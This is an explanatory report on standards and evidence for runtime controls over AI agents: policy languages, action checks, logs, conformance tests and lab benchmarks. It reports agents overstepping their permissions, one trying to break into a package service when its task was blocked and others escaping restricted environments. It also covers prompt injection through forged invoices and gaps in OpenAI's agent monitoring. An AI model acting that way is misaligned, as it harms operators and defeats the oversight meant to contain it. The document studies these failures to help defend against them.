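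A second gap is that MCP's authorisation assumes a person at a browser. The project's August roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists cases that don't fit, such as an agent acting for a user who is away, or an agent starting helper agents that should have less authority than it has. Many existing services rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens instead. The working group on agent identity was still forming in August.

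NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends the existing standards SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities, and OAuth 2.0, the usual way to delegate access to online services. It also points to newer work, including Transaction Tokens, which would carry the limits on an agent's authority from one helper to the next, so that each delegation can narrow that authority. Consumer agents are harder because people often give an agent their own password, and the service then can't tell the agent from the person.

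NIST has not yet produced a standard for agents. It started an AI Agent Standards Initiative early in 2026, promising research and guidelines, and in February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments, including on whether a demonstration would be the best result. A demonstration could show companies how to combine the existing parts, but it would not fill the gaps between them.

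The industry agrees most on the tool request. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The foundation's top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (InfoQ, 2025), and OpenAI contributed one of the three founding projects. The foundation therefore includes the large AI developers that are missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance. It added 97 members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and another 43 by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). Claude's directory alone lists more than 950 MCP services (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*).

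MCP standardises the form of a request much better than its meaning. A service can label each tool with hints, such as whether it only reads data or might destroy it. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, which is a sensible default. But the service writes its own labels, so a dishonest one can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on these labels, acknowledges that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

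Labels on single tools also don't show the danger of combining tools. The March post cites the programmer Simon Willison's rule that data theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The invoice agent meets all three conditions because it reads the company's orders, opens invoices written by strangers, and writes payment references that reach the supplier once a clerk releases the payment. No label on the drafting tool would reveal this. Five proposals for new labels were open in March, and some would help a client recognise such combinations.

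### Policy and decision

Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, is a good candidate for the policy. The company could write its rules for drafts like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"createDraft",
  resource == Service::"accounting"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createDraft",
  resource
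)
when { context.amount > 10000 };
```

The first rule lets the agent create drafts, and the second forbids any draft above €10,000. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, so the agent can't release payments. A `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. The language has no loops, so every evaluation ends, and a solver can compare two policies much as OpenShell's prover does.

Cedar, however, leaves the vocabulary to its users. One vendor may call an action `createDraft` while another calls it `payments.write`, and the second name may also cover releases. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) points out that policy languages such as Cedar can evaluate a rule but do not define how a product intercepts an action. Adoption is another obstacle. Even NVIDIA's platform has two policy languages, because OpenShell has its own policy format and Sentry uses Open Policy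 Agent's.

Errico's AARM is the most complete attempt to specify the decision. It is an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they happen, and it requires five possible answers:

| Answer | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|
| Allow | It goes ahead unchanged |
| Deny | Nothing reaches the accounting service |
| Modify | It goes ahead with altered details, such as a lower amount |
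| Step up | It waits for a person's approval |
| Defer | It waits until the system has enough information to decide |

AARM also requires the system to deny a deferred action if time runs out. Any action that depends on the deferred one must wait too, and the system must limit how many can wait at once.

AARM does not yet define a wire protocol, meaning the exact messages two products would exchange. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification defines such messages, but its basic answer is yes or no. A runtime that supports only those two answers would have to treat "wait for the clerk" as a refusal, and the agent might then look for another way to finish the task.

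AARM also asks systems to judge whether an action fits what the user requested. One optional method converts the original request, r₀, and the current action, aₙ, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures the distance between them:

**d = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))**

A distance near zero means that the agent's action is similar to its assigned task. If the clerk asked the agent to process invoices, an attempt to change a firewall would score high, but a draft based on a forged invoice would still score low. Errico sets no universal threshold and lets each operator choose the model that calculates the distance, so one conforming product could allow an action that another defers.

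### Logs, stop orders and hardware evidence

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events, is the obvious choice for logs. OpenShell can already export its logs in this format, according to NVIDIA's documentation. OCSF 1.8.0, from March 2026, added fields for the AI model and its messages, according to AWS. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* extends an older event class, meant for ordinary software requests, to record an agent's tool calls.

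Given these options, one product could record the €4,200 draft as a network connection, another as a software request and a third as an AI operation. All three records could be valid OCSF, but an investigator searching for one kind would miss the others. A standard for agents would have to choose one form and require a shared identifier that links the draft to the decision that allowed it.

OCSF describes events but doesn't prove that a record is genuine. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format that covers an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. The draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, and its first version was due to expire on 29 August. A signature would not show whether the product had left something out of the record.

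Stop orders have the weakest candidates for a common standard. MCP's maintainers warn in their roadmap that the protocol could end up with three ways of handling unfinished work and no shared way to cancel it. Even a shared method would only cancel a job at one service while the agent continued elsewhere. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile comes closer because it lets an identity provider tell other services that a session is no longer valid. This can help withdraw access, but the profile has no order for ending a process or cutting off a model.

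The IETF published a common architecture for hardware evidence in 2023. It separates the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier that checks it, and the party that relies on the result. That would let the invoice company use an independent verifier instead of trusting the cloud provider. But the architecture doesn't specify which facts matter for an agent. The company needs to know that the only route to the model goes through the watchdog, and a fingerprint of the watchdog's software can't show how the cables are connected. The Open Secure AI Alliance includes hardware identity and evidence in its diagram of the agent stack, but its only open proposal is for the incident exchange.

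### One policy in two products

Suppose the invoice company loads the Cedar policy into two products, and both accept it. The first is a network gateway that checks the name of each tool but not the details of the request. The second is a hook in the harness that checks every detail, but only for tool calls that pass through the harness.

| Attempt | Gateway | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of €4,200 | Allowed | Allowed |
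| Draft of €50,000 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Payment release, from a script the agent wrote | Blocked | Never checked |
| Any draft while the policy service is down | Blocked | Allowed, if the vendor put availability first |

The second row depends on how Cedar handles errors. The gateway doesn't know the amount, so evaluating the `forbid` rule produces an error. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, which leaves only the rule that permits drafts. If the company had written a single rule permitting drafts up to €10,000, the same error would have blocked every draft. A person would read the two versions as equivalent, and they behave identically in the hook. A product can avoid the problem by refusing any request that lacks a required detail, but a standard would have to require this.

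AARM would settle some of these differences. Its first requirement rules out any mode that lets actions through without a policy check, so a hook that allowed drafts during an outage would not conform. But Errico's description of hooks contradicts this requirement by treating such a mode as a setting the operator can choose. Errico also says that either a gateway or a hook can conform on its own, but rates the hook lower for resistance to bypass. Two products could therefore both be described as AARM-compliant and still handle the script differently.

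### What a conformance test would measure

The table above is a very small conformance test. A full one could replace the model with a program that sends the same requests every time, and the real accounting service with a dummy that records whatever reaches it. The tester would install the standard policy and then:

1. send permitted and forbidden requests by every route, including tool calls, scripts and helper agents
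2. leave out details that the policy needs
3. disconnect the policy service, and then the log
4. withdraw a permission while a request is in progress
5. order a stop and time the last effect on the dummy service
6. compare the product's log with the dummy's own record.

The result should depend on what reached the dummy service, since a product may report that it blocked something when it didn't. The result also needs to include two error rates, one for forbidden actions that got through and one for permitted actions that the product refused, because a product that blocks everything would score perfectly on the first.

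Passing a large fixed test gives only limited assurance. If a product blocks all of n randomly chosen forbidden requests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 requests. An agent taking five actions a second makes 300 attempts in a minute, and it doesn't choose them at random, because it learns from each refusal where to try next. Skilled testers therefore also need to look for gaps that the fixed test misses, and they can permanently add any they find to the test.

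The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a working example of the fixed kind. Its maintainers rate the software kits that developers use to build MCP products. According to the protocol's documentation, a top-tier kit must pass every applicable test, and a second-tier kit must pass 80% of them. Under a related proposal, each sentence that sets a mandatory requirement in a new part of the specification must have a test or a documented reason for not having one. This is because developers translate an English text into code, and Model Context Protocol describes every translation as a chance for the two to diverge. Some of the tests simulate attacks, according to Carleton, who leads the work at Anthropic. But the tests measure whether software follows the protocol, not how well it constrains an agent.

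The maintainers of each official kit run the tests themselves and publish the results. The tests are easy enough to repeat with every release. This arrangement works because anyone else can run the same tests and expose a false claim, but it would be weaker for a hardware watchdog, since few outsiders own the equipment.

AARM has a different procedure. Its *Conformance Requirements* tells vendors to run their product in real use, compile evidence for each requirement and submit it. They receive a report within 14 days. Vanta, a compliance software company, donated the AARM specification to the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation, and Errico still leads its development, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. Airia (2026), a software company that announced its conformance in August, advertises "independently verified runtime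 enforcement". A buyer should ask how much of the evidence the reviewers reproduced.

The buyer should also ask whether the reviewers used Errico's paper or the summary on AARM's website. The paper requires each record to identify the person, the service account, the agent and the session, but the summary mentions only the agent. A record that named the agent but not the clerk would satisfy the summary, but it wouldn't show who requested a fraudulent draft.

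No single group is well placed to do all the testing. Vendors could run the fixed tests on every release, and accredited laboratories could repeat them on the hardware and search for gaps. The invoice company would have to run the fixed tests on its own installation, because neither a vendor nor a laboratory can find a rule the company left in log-only mode.

### The Trusted Platform Module

Computer makers have standardised a hardware security component before. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip, or an equivalent part of a larger one, that protects keys and records which software a computer started. It keeps the record in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. When the computer loads a program, the TPM combines the program's fingerprint with the old contents of a register:

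**new value = hash(old value ‖ fingerprint)**

The hash function's output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. A malicious program that loads later can add its own entry but can't restore the value the register would have had without that entry. The TPM can then sign the register values for a remote verifier, which makes the TPM one of the earliest widely available tools for attestation.

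| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft form an alliance to write the specification |
| 2001 | The alliance publishes the first version |
| 2003 | A successor, the Trusted Computing Group, takes over and publishes TPM 1.2 |
| 2009 | TPM 1.2 becomes an international standard |
| 2014 | The group publishes TPM 2.0, which is incompatible with 1.2 |
| 2021 | Microsoft makes TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11 |

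The first specification took less than two years, but it took 22 years for the most common desktop operating system to require the chip. Besides describing the chip's commands, the group wrote separate profiles for different kinds of machine, published reference code, and set up a certification scheme that combines conformance tests with a security evaluation by an independent laboratory.

The result was a component that many manufacturers can supply and nearly every new Windows computer has. It protects the keys for disk encryption and signing in, usually without the owner noticing. Attestation to outsiders was one of its original purposes but spread much less. A verifier needs a list of approved fingerprints, and any update to a computer's firmware or operating system can change its fingerprints. Companies keep these lists current for fleets of similar servers, but doing so for millions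 of different PCs is far harder. Developers update agent runtimes every few weeks, so verifiers would have the same problem with them unless vendors published each release's fingerprints in a common format.

Certification didn't guarantee security either. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from Infineon, a major supplier, had been generating weak keys for years despite passing security evaluations. In 2023, the security company Quarkslab reported memory errors in the TPM 2.0 reference code, which many manufacturers had built into their products.

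The TPM was also easier to standardise. It carries out a short list of commands that don't depend on what the computer is used for, whereas an agent policy has to express what a company wants its agent to do.

### Whether to standardise now

A standard would let the invoice company change vendors without rewriting its policy by hand. Auditors could run one set of tests on every company instead of learning how each product defines "blocked". The security newsletter Resilient Cyber makes a similar case for AARM, arguing that the field had many lists of threats but no specification of what a runtime security system must do.

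A common standard would also spread fixes faster. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that MCP's July revision made a check on the source of a sign-in response mandatory, which blocks a class of attacks that confuse one identity provider with another. Every product that follows the new version has to include the check, so vendors don't each have to discover the problem themselves.

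A standard could lock everyone into the company that wrote it, although lock-in already exists because each vendor has its own policy format. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, wants OpenShell to become a common foundation but observes that NVIDIA would then control the boundary around agents that run on its competitors' models. Ashley answers that the licence lets others copy the code and continue without NVIDIA. This is only partly reassuring, because whoever copies it gains neither customers nor a say in the original format. A better safeguard is to approve no part of the standard until two independent products pass the same tests. For hardware, the standard could specify the evidence that a watchdog must provide without naming a chip, so that AMD or Intel could build one.

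A shared design could also give every user the same flaw, as the TPM's reference code did for many manufacturers. THE Journal's article on the alliance notes that NVIDIA itself argued for tools from many vendors to avoid single points of failure. Standardising the messages and tests, and leaving the code to each vendor, would reduce this risk. A mistake in the specification would still expose everyone at once, though they would know what to fix, and one new test could show who had fixed it.

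The objection that a standard could come too early is harder to answer. MCP originally required a service to remember each session, which made large installations awkward to run. The July 2026 revision removed that requirement, 20 months after the first release. If governments had written the original design into purchasing rules in 2025, they would have made the awkward version compulsory. Similarly, TPM 1.2 relied on the hash function SHA-1. Cryptographers began to break SHA-1 within two years of TPM 1.2's publication, but a replacement for the standard took until 2014.

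MCP's maintainers keep the core small and put newer features into extensions that can change on their own schedule. They also promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. A safety standard could do the same, with a faster procedure for features that turn out to be dangerous. The industry could probably agree on an agent identifier and a log record now, because companies already exchange similar things. It has much less experience judging whether an action fits the user's intent, so any threshold a committee chose this year would be a guess.

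Finally, companies may work towards the certificate and neglect security. Infineon's chips show that this can happen even with independent laboratories, and a scheme in which vendors supply the evidence is easier to satisfy. Secret or frequently changed tests would make it harder to build a product just to pass. A rule that suspends a certificate when the product fails in use, until the vendor explains why the test missed the failure, would also make this harder. Each certificate should also state the version, settings and routes that the tester covered. The invoice company could then see, for instance, that nobody had tested scripts, and add a second control for them.

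## Evidence on whether these controls reduce incidents

A product can pass every conformance test without reducing incidents. To show a reduction, researchers would have to compare agents in real use, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a comparison for OpenShell, Sentry or any similar platform. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, reconstructions of past incidents and counts of public reports.

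### What a fair comparison would need

Suppose the invoice company has 200 agents and wants to know whether OpenShell makes them safer. It could run 100 of them, chosen at random, inside OpenShell and leave the rest in their existing harness. The choice should be random because departments that volunteer for a security product are probably already more careful than the others. Both groups would handle similar invoices, and the company would compare their incidents per unit of work.

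The company would also have to count incidents the same way for both groups. OpenShell logs the requests it refuses, so the agents inside it would appear to misbehave more than the agents outside, whose attempts nobody records. The US definition of a control incident has a similar bias, because an agent with few controls has few to compromise. A fairer measure is what reached the accounting service, such as unauthorised payments, which the company can count for both groups from the service's own records.

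Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be very large. Call one agent installation running for one year a deployment-year. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the incident rates without and with the platform, the number of deployment-years needed in each group is roughly

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 2 incidents to 1 per 1,000 deployment-years, a study would need 7.84 × 0.003 / 0.001², or about 23,500 deployment-years per group. Researchers would expect about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. NVIDIA launched its platform on 28 September, so reaching 23,500 deployment-years per group by 5 December would have required about 126,000 installations in each group, all running since launch day.

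A more effective platform would be easier to study. Detecting a fall from 2 to 0.2 incidents per 1,000 deployment-years would take about 5,300 deployment-years per group. Counting near misses would also help. If they are ten times as common as incidents and the platform halved them, detecting the drop from 20 to 10 would take only about 2,350. These figures assume that incidents are independent, which is optimistic because a single flaw in a shared service can affect hundreds of agents at once, as happened in July. A study would then need more data.

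### Controlled tests of rules outside the model

Because incidents are rare, testers attack agents on purpose in the laboratory. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks involving email, banking or travel and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. They measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it divides the agent between two models. The first reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but cannot call tools or change the program. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

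In the invoice agent, the first model might write a program that reads an invoice, looks up the order and creates a draft. An invoice containing the words "release all payments" could not add a step to that program. The invoice could still supply a fraudster's account number, and only a rule about which sources the agent may trust for account numbers would stop that.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs, without changing the agent's design. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the work continues. The solver Z3, which OpenShell's prover also uses, checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

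The main Progent test imitated a careless user by approving all of those requests. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions so similar to those of legitimate tools that a human reviewer could also confuse them.

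Two papers from October 2026 test other fixed rules. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into checks on tool calls and compares them with tool filtering, which removes whole tools that a task does not seem to need. *CT0* (2026) includes a guard that blocks text matching set patterns. The table also includes task-completion figures for CaMeL and Progent from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026).

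| Control | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Ruled out by design, for the attacks it covers | 77%, against 84% without it |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | 76.3%, against 79.4% |
| Rules in *NOMOS* | 0% | 70.8%, against 79.2% |
| Tool filtering in *NOMOS* | 11.8% | 58.3%, against 79.2% |
| Fixed patterns in *CT0* | 0 of 64, against 16 of 64 | 18 of 64 while under attack, against 42 of 64 |

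The rows come from different models and attacks, so they do not form a ranking. Some also rest on small samples. The loss of 8.3 percentage points in *NOMOS* is four runs out of 48. Its rate of zero comes from 288 attack runs, which would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% even if every run had been independent.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what failed tasks and successful frauds cost. Suppose each task the invoice agent fails costs the company €5 of a clerk's time, and each successful fraud costs €10,000. Losing 8.3% of tasks costs about €0.42 per invoice, so the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one fraud in every 24,000 invoices. A company with less to lose from fraud might prefer a cheaper defence. *NOMOS* reports that repeating the user's request after each tool call costs almost nothing but lets about a third of attacks through. One of the guard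 models in *CT0* let 2 of 64 attacks through, and the agent completed 22 of 32 ordinary tasks with it, compared with 23 without a guard.

The main Progent test used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and newer models are better at resisting hidden instructions on their own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition in which all 13 frontier models sometimes obeyed such instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Outside rules therefore have fewer successful attacks to prevent than the 39.9% figure suggests. But even at a 0.5% rate, a fraudster who sent 200 forged invoices could expect one to work.

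### A small test that includes OpenShell

Singh and Srinivasa's experiments come closest to testing NVIDIA's software. The main experiments cover 410 runs of small coding tasks, all with one model. The researchers recorded which files changed and what data reached the receiving service, rather than relying on the controls' own logs.

A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm. It also blocked legitimate uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. The researchers then added a separate program that sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. This restored the uploads but let secrets out by the same route, because the rule checked where the data was going and not what it contained. Checking the content stopped the leaks in the pilot but missed two attacks in the larger set.

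In a further 80 runs, the researchers combined OpenShell with another company's guard and found the same pattern. OpenShell contained the tested attacks that the guard had missed, and leaks returned when the researchers restored the approved route. Twelve of the 80 runs produced no valid score. In a final experiment, a rule specifying exactly what the agent could publish blocked the attack but also rejected harmless differences in formatting. A more tolerant version fixed that, but the researchers ran it only four times.

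The company can learn very little from the strict sandbox's perfect score, because the invoice agent has to send data to the accounting service. The company needs to know how often data leaks through the draft's free-text field under its own rules, and how many legitimate drafts those rules reject.

*AIR* (2026) tests a system that writes new rules after incidents in simulated tasks. A coding agent had 54 incidents in the first round of 100 tasks, 6 in the second and none in the third. Rules learned from one round suited the next because the tasks all carried similar risks, but risks change more in real work.

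Outside a simulation, it is harder to tell whether these controls reduce incidents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes one developer who recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all between early September and mid-October, and added guardrails in response. In 71 cases, the developer could not tell whether the fix had worked. In 53 of those, less than a week had passed since the fix.

### Agents that overstep without hidden instructions

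Most of these tests start with an attacker, as do all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, another benchmark for hidden instructions. But nobody planted instructions for OpenAI's agents in July. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events, including 92 failures that no adversary triggered. Real harm followed in 87 of the 92.

Some of the results should still apply to overeager agents that nobody has attacked. If a policy forbids payment releases, the enforcement point should reject a release whether a forged invoice prompted it or the agent attempted it on its own. *Bounded Agents* tests this directly by inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's work, as though the model had already been manipulated into making it. A rule that blocks the call in that test should also block the same call from an overeager agent.

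An agent blocked from following an attacker's hidden instructions may act very differently afterward from one blocked from overstepping on its own. In a typical test of hidden instructions, the user's task is achievable, so an agent that cannot carry out the attacker's step can return to that task. An agent that oversteps on its own may have no permitted way to finish its task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incidents, only one of which occurred in deployment. In six, the records show that the agent could not complete the task within its permitted scope. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help.

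OpenAI's technical report describes an early case. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents on the internet, but its network rules blocked access to them. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The network rules worked, but the agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the package service.

A feature that helps against hidden instructions could make this problem worse. When Progent blocks a call, its default message tells the agent to try other tools or inputs and continue with the user's task. This is useful when the agent has just read a forged invoice, but if the user's task is impossible, the message encourages the agent to look for a way around the rule.

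A test of whether agents overstep their permissions without being told to would need to include tasks they can't finish within those permissions. It would also need to give them a clear way to stop and report the problem, and record what they do over several hours. A low attack rate on AgentDojo doesn't show whether agents overstep in this way.

### NVIDIA's prevention claim

NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach "if it was being used in frontier labs for model evaluation early on", according to Reuters' *Nvidia releases safety software tools to stop AI agents from misbehaving*. But the full platform did not exist in July. NVIDIA introduced Sentry in September, and earlier versions of OpenShell ran the supervisor inside the sandbox workload.

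The current version would still have depended on OpenAI's settings, and the choices would probably have fallen to several teams.

| Necessary setting | Who would have had to choose it |
|---|---|
| Let the package service contact only a short list of package sources, with a separate device enforcing the list | The staff who run the research network |
| Give each test run its own credentials | The staff who run the sandboxes |
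| Keep the outside limits on when testers turn off a model's usual safeguards | The evaluation team |
| Stop a run automatically when an agent probes the network | The security team, with the evaluation team's agreement |

OpenAI had already tried a similar measure. When it repaired the package service in early July, it also restricted the types of request that agents could send there, but agents got out through a different flaw two days later. Narrower rules on requests weren't enough while the service itself could reach the internet, though the incident doesn't show that OpenShell would have failed.

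The first setting in the table therefore looks the most promising, because it would have limited the package service even after agents exploited its flaws. Hugging Face could not have made this change, since the service belonged to OpenAI.

OpenAI now believes that developers should go further than an approved list and train frontier models with no live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on "sandboxing alone" for highly capable models.

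OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have given an early warning also depends on how staff would have responded. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes staff would have had time to intervene. In June, however, staff let a run continue after an alert.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) makes the broader claim that working harness controls would have fully prevented 40 of 52 public incidents. Like the companies' claims, this is a judgement made in hindsight. Someone who knows which route an agent took can always name a control that would have blocked it, but cannot know whether the agent would have found another route.

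NVIDIA could test its claim more fairly by giving the platform to engineers who don't know how the agents escaped, asking them to set it up for the same kind of evaluation, and then running equally capable agents inside it. OpenAI says it already has teams of its strongest models attack its containment system. At NVIDIA's launch, Boitano would not comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor training runs, according to NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'*.

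### How much agent activity the monitors covered

Any estimate of what monitoring can prevent depends on how much activity the monitors cover. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which one employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal monitoring. They had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen staff.

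METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface that programs use to request output from a model, was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports "substantial uncertainty in both directions". For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

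The monitors could examine eligible traffic, but they might not recognise every harmful action in it. If they recognised 90% of the harmful actions in eligible traffic, and harm were spread evenly across all traffic, they would catch between 68% and 85% of all harmful actions. However, harm is unlikely to be spread evenly. The July intrusion began in cybersecurity tests that these monitors did not cover, so they may have covered a much smaller share of the risk than of the traffic.

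The evaluators also found weaknesses that could have let some agent activity go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. They published only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

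The 75–94% estimate describes the system on or before 21 July. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that involved models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This monitoring should make its research safer, but it will also reveal more incidents.

### Why more reports can mean less risk

The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the US practices in TechRadar counts more than 80 unauthorised agent actions, based on lab reports and other documented instances. Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October. The article does not list the 80, so readers can't reconcile the two figures.

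Part of the gap may come from what each side counts as one incident. The July intrusion could count as one incident, as two (one per compromised outside service) or as about 700 (one per participating agent). Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates to reach 487 records. Turning either 30 or 80 into a rate would also require knowing how much the agents worked.

The number of public reports depends on four things:

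**reports = amount of use × incident rate × share discovered × share disclosed**

The number of publicly reported incidents can rise even when controls make incidents less frequent. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks in one year and cause 100 incidents, of which their operators discover and disclose 20. The next year the agents complete the same number of tasks, and better controls cut incidents by 40%, to 60. Monitoring and reporting also improve, so operators discover and disclose 36 of the 60, which is 80% more reports than the year before.

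A company could also improve its public record by looking for incidents less carefully. Examining a random sample of activity in the same way each year could correct for this. OpenAI already takes a random 5% of the traffic that its first filter does not flag and sends it to the next stage of review. If it published the amount of traffic and what reviewers found in the sample, outsiders could estimate how much the first filter misses. To compare years, OpenAI would also have to keep the later stages the same or rerun the old samples through the new stages.

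Incident collections can be misleading even when each record is accurate. Among records of generative AI systems that took an action themselves, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8% of cases involving agents that needed human approval and 54% of cases involving fully autonomous agents. This gap may reflect the types of records in each group rather than the effect of approvals. Only two of the records for approval-based agents came from observed attacks or accidental failures, compared with 33 for autonomous agents. The others were mostly laboratory demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities, which rarely involve real harm. The registry's compilers therefore say that it can't be used to determine how well controls work.

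NASA states that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects cannot establish how often events happen or provide a stable trend. SAFE would have the same problem unless its members also reported how much they use their agents and which controls were active.

### The comparison with web browsers

NVIDIA's launch post compares agent sandboxes with browser sandboxes and claims that Amazon, Google, Netflix and Meta were built on the trust that browser sandboxes created. The dates don't fit this claim well. Amazon, Netflix and Google began in the 1990s and Facebook in 2004, but Google didn't release Chrome, which made sandboxed tabs a central feature, until 2008. The post also credits encrypted connections, which arrived much earlier and probably did more for online shopping.

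The evidence is better for the narrower claim that sandboxes contain attacks on browsers. In 2008 the designers of Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, examined recently disclosed browser flaws and estimated that their design would have contained about 70% of those that let an attacker run code. This was also a judgement about past flaws, but it counted a defined set, including those the sandbox would not have contained. NVIDIA could make a similar estimate for published agent incidents.

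Later counts show no simple decline in attacks. Google's Project Zero team tracks flaws in browsers, phones and other software that attackers exploit before a fix is available. It recorded 25 in 2020 and 58 in 2021, and attributed the increase mainly to better detection and disclosure. Browser makers also introduced automatic updates and dropped risky plug-ins, so any improvement can't be attributed to the sandbox alone.

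Agent sandboxes will be harder to evaluate than browser sandboxes because each OpenShell operator writes a different policy, while everyone who uses the same version of a browser gets nearly the same limits on web pages. An overall incident rate for OpenShell would combine agents that can read one folder with agents that can reach half a company's systems. It would also combine policies that block violations with policies that only log them. The invoice company would need results for agents with permissions like those it grants.
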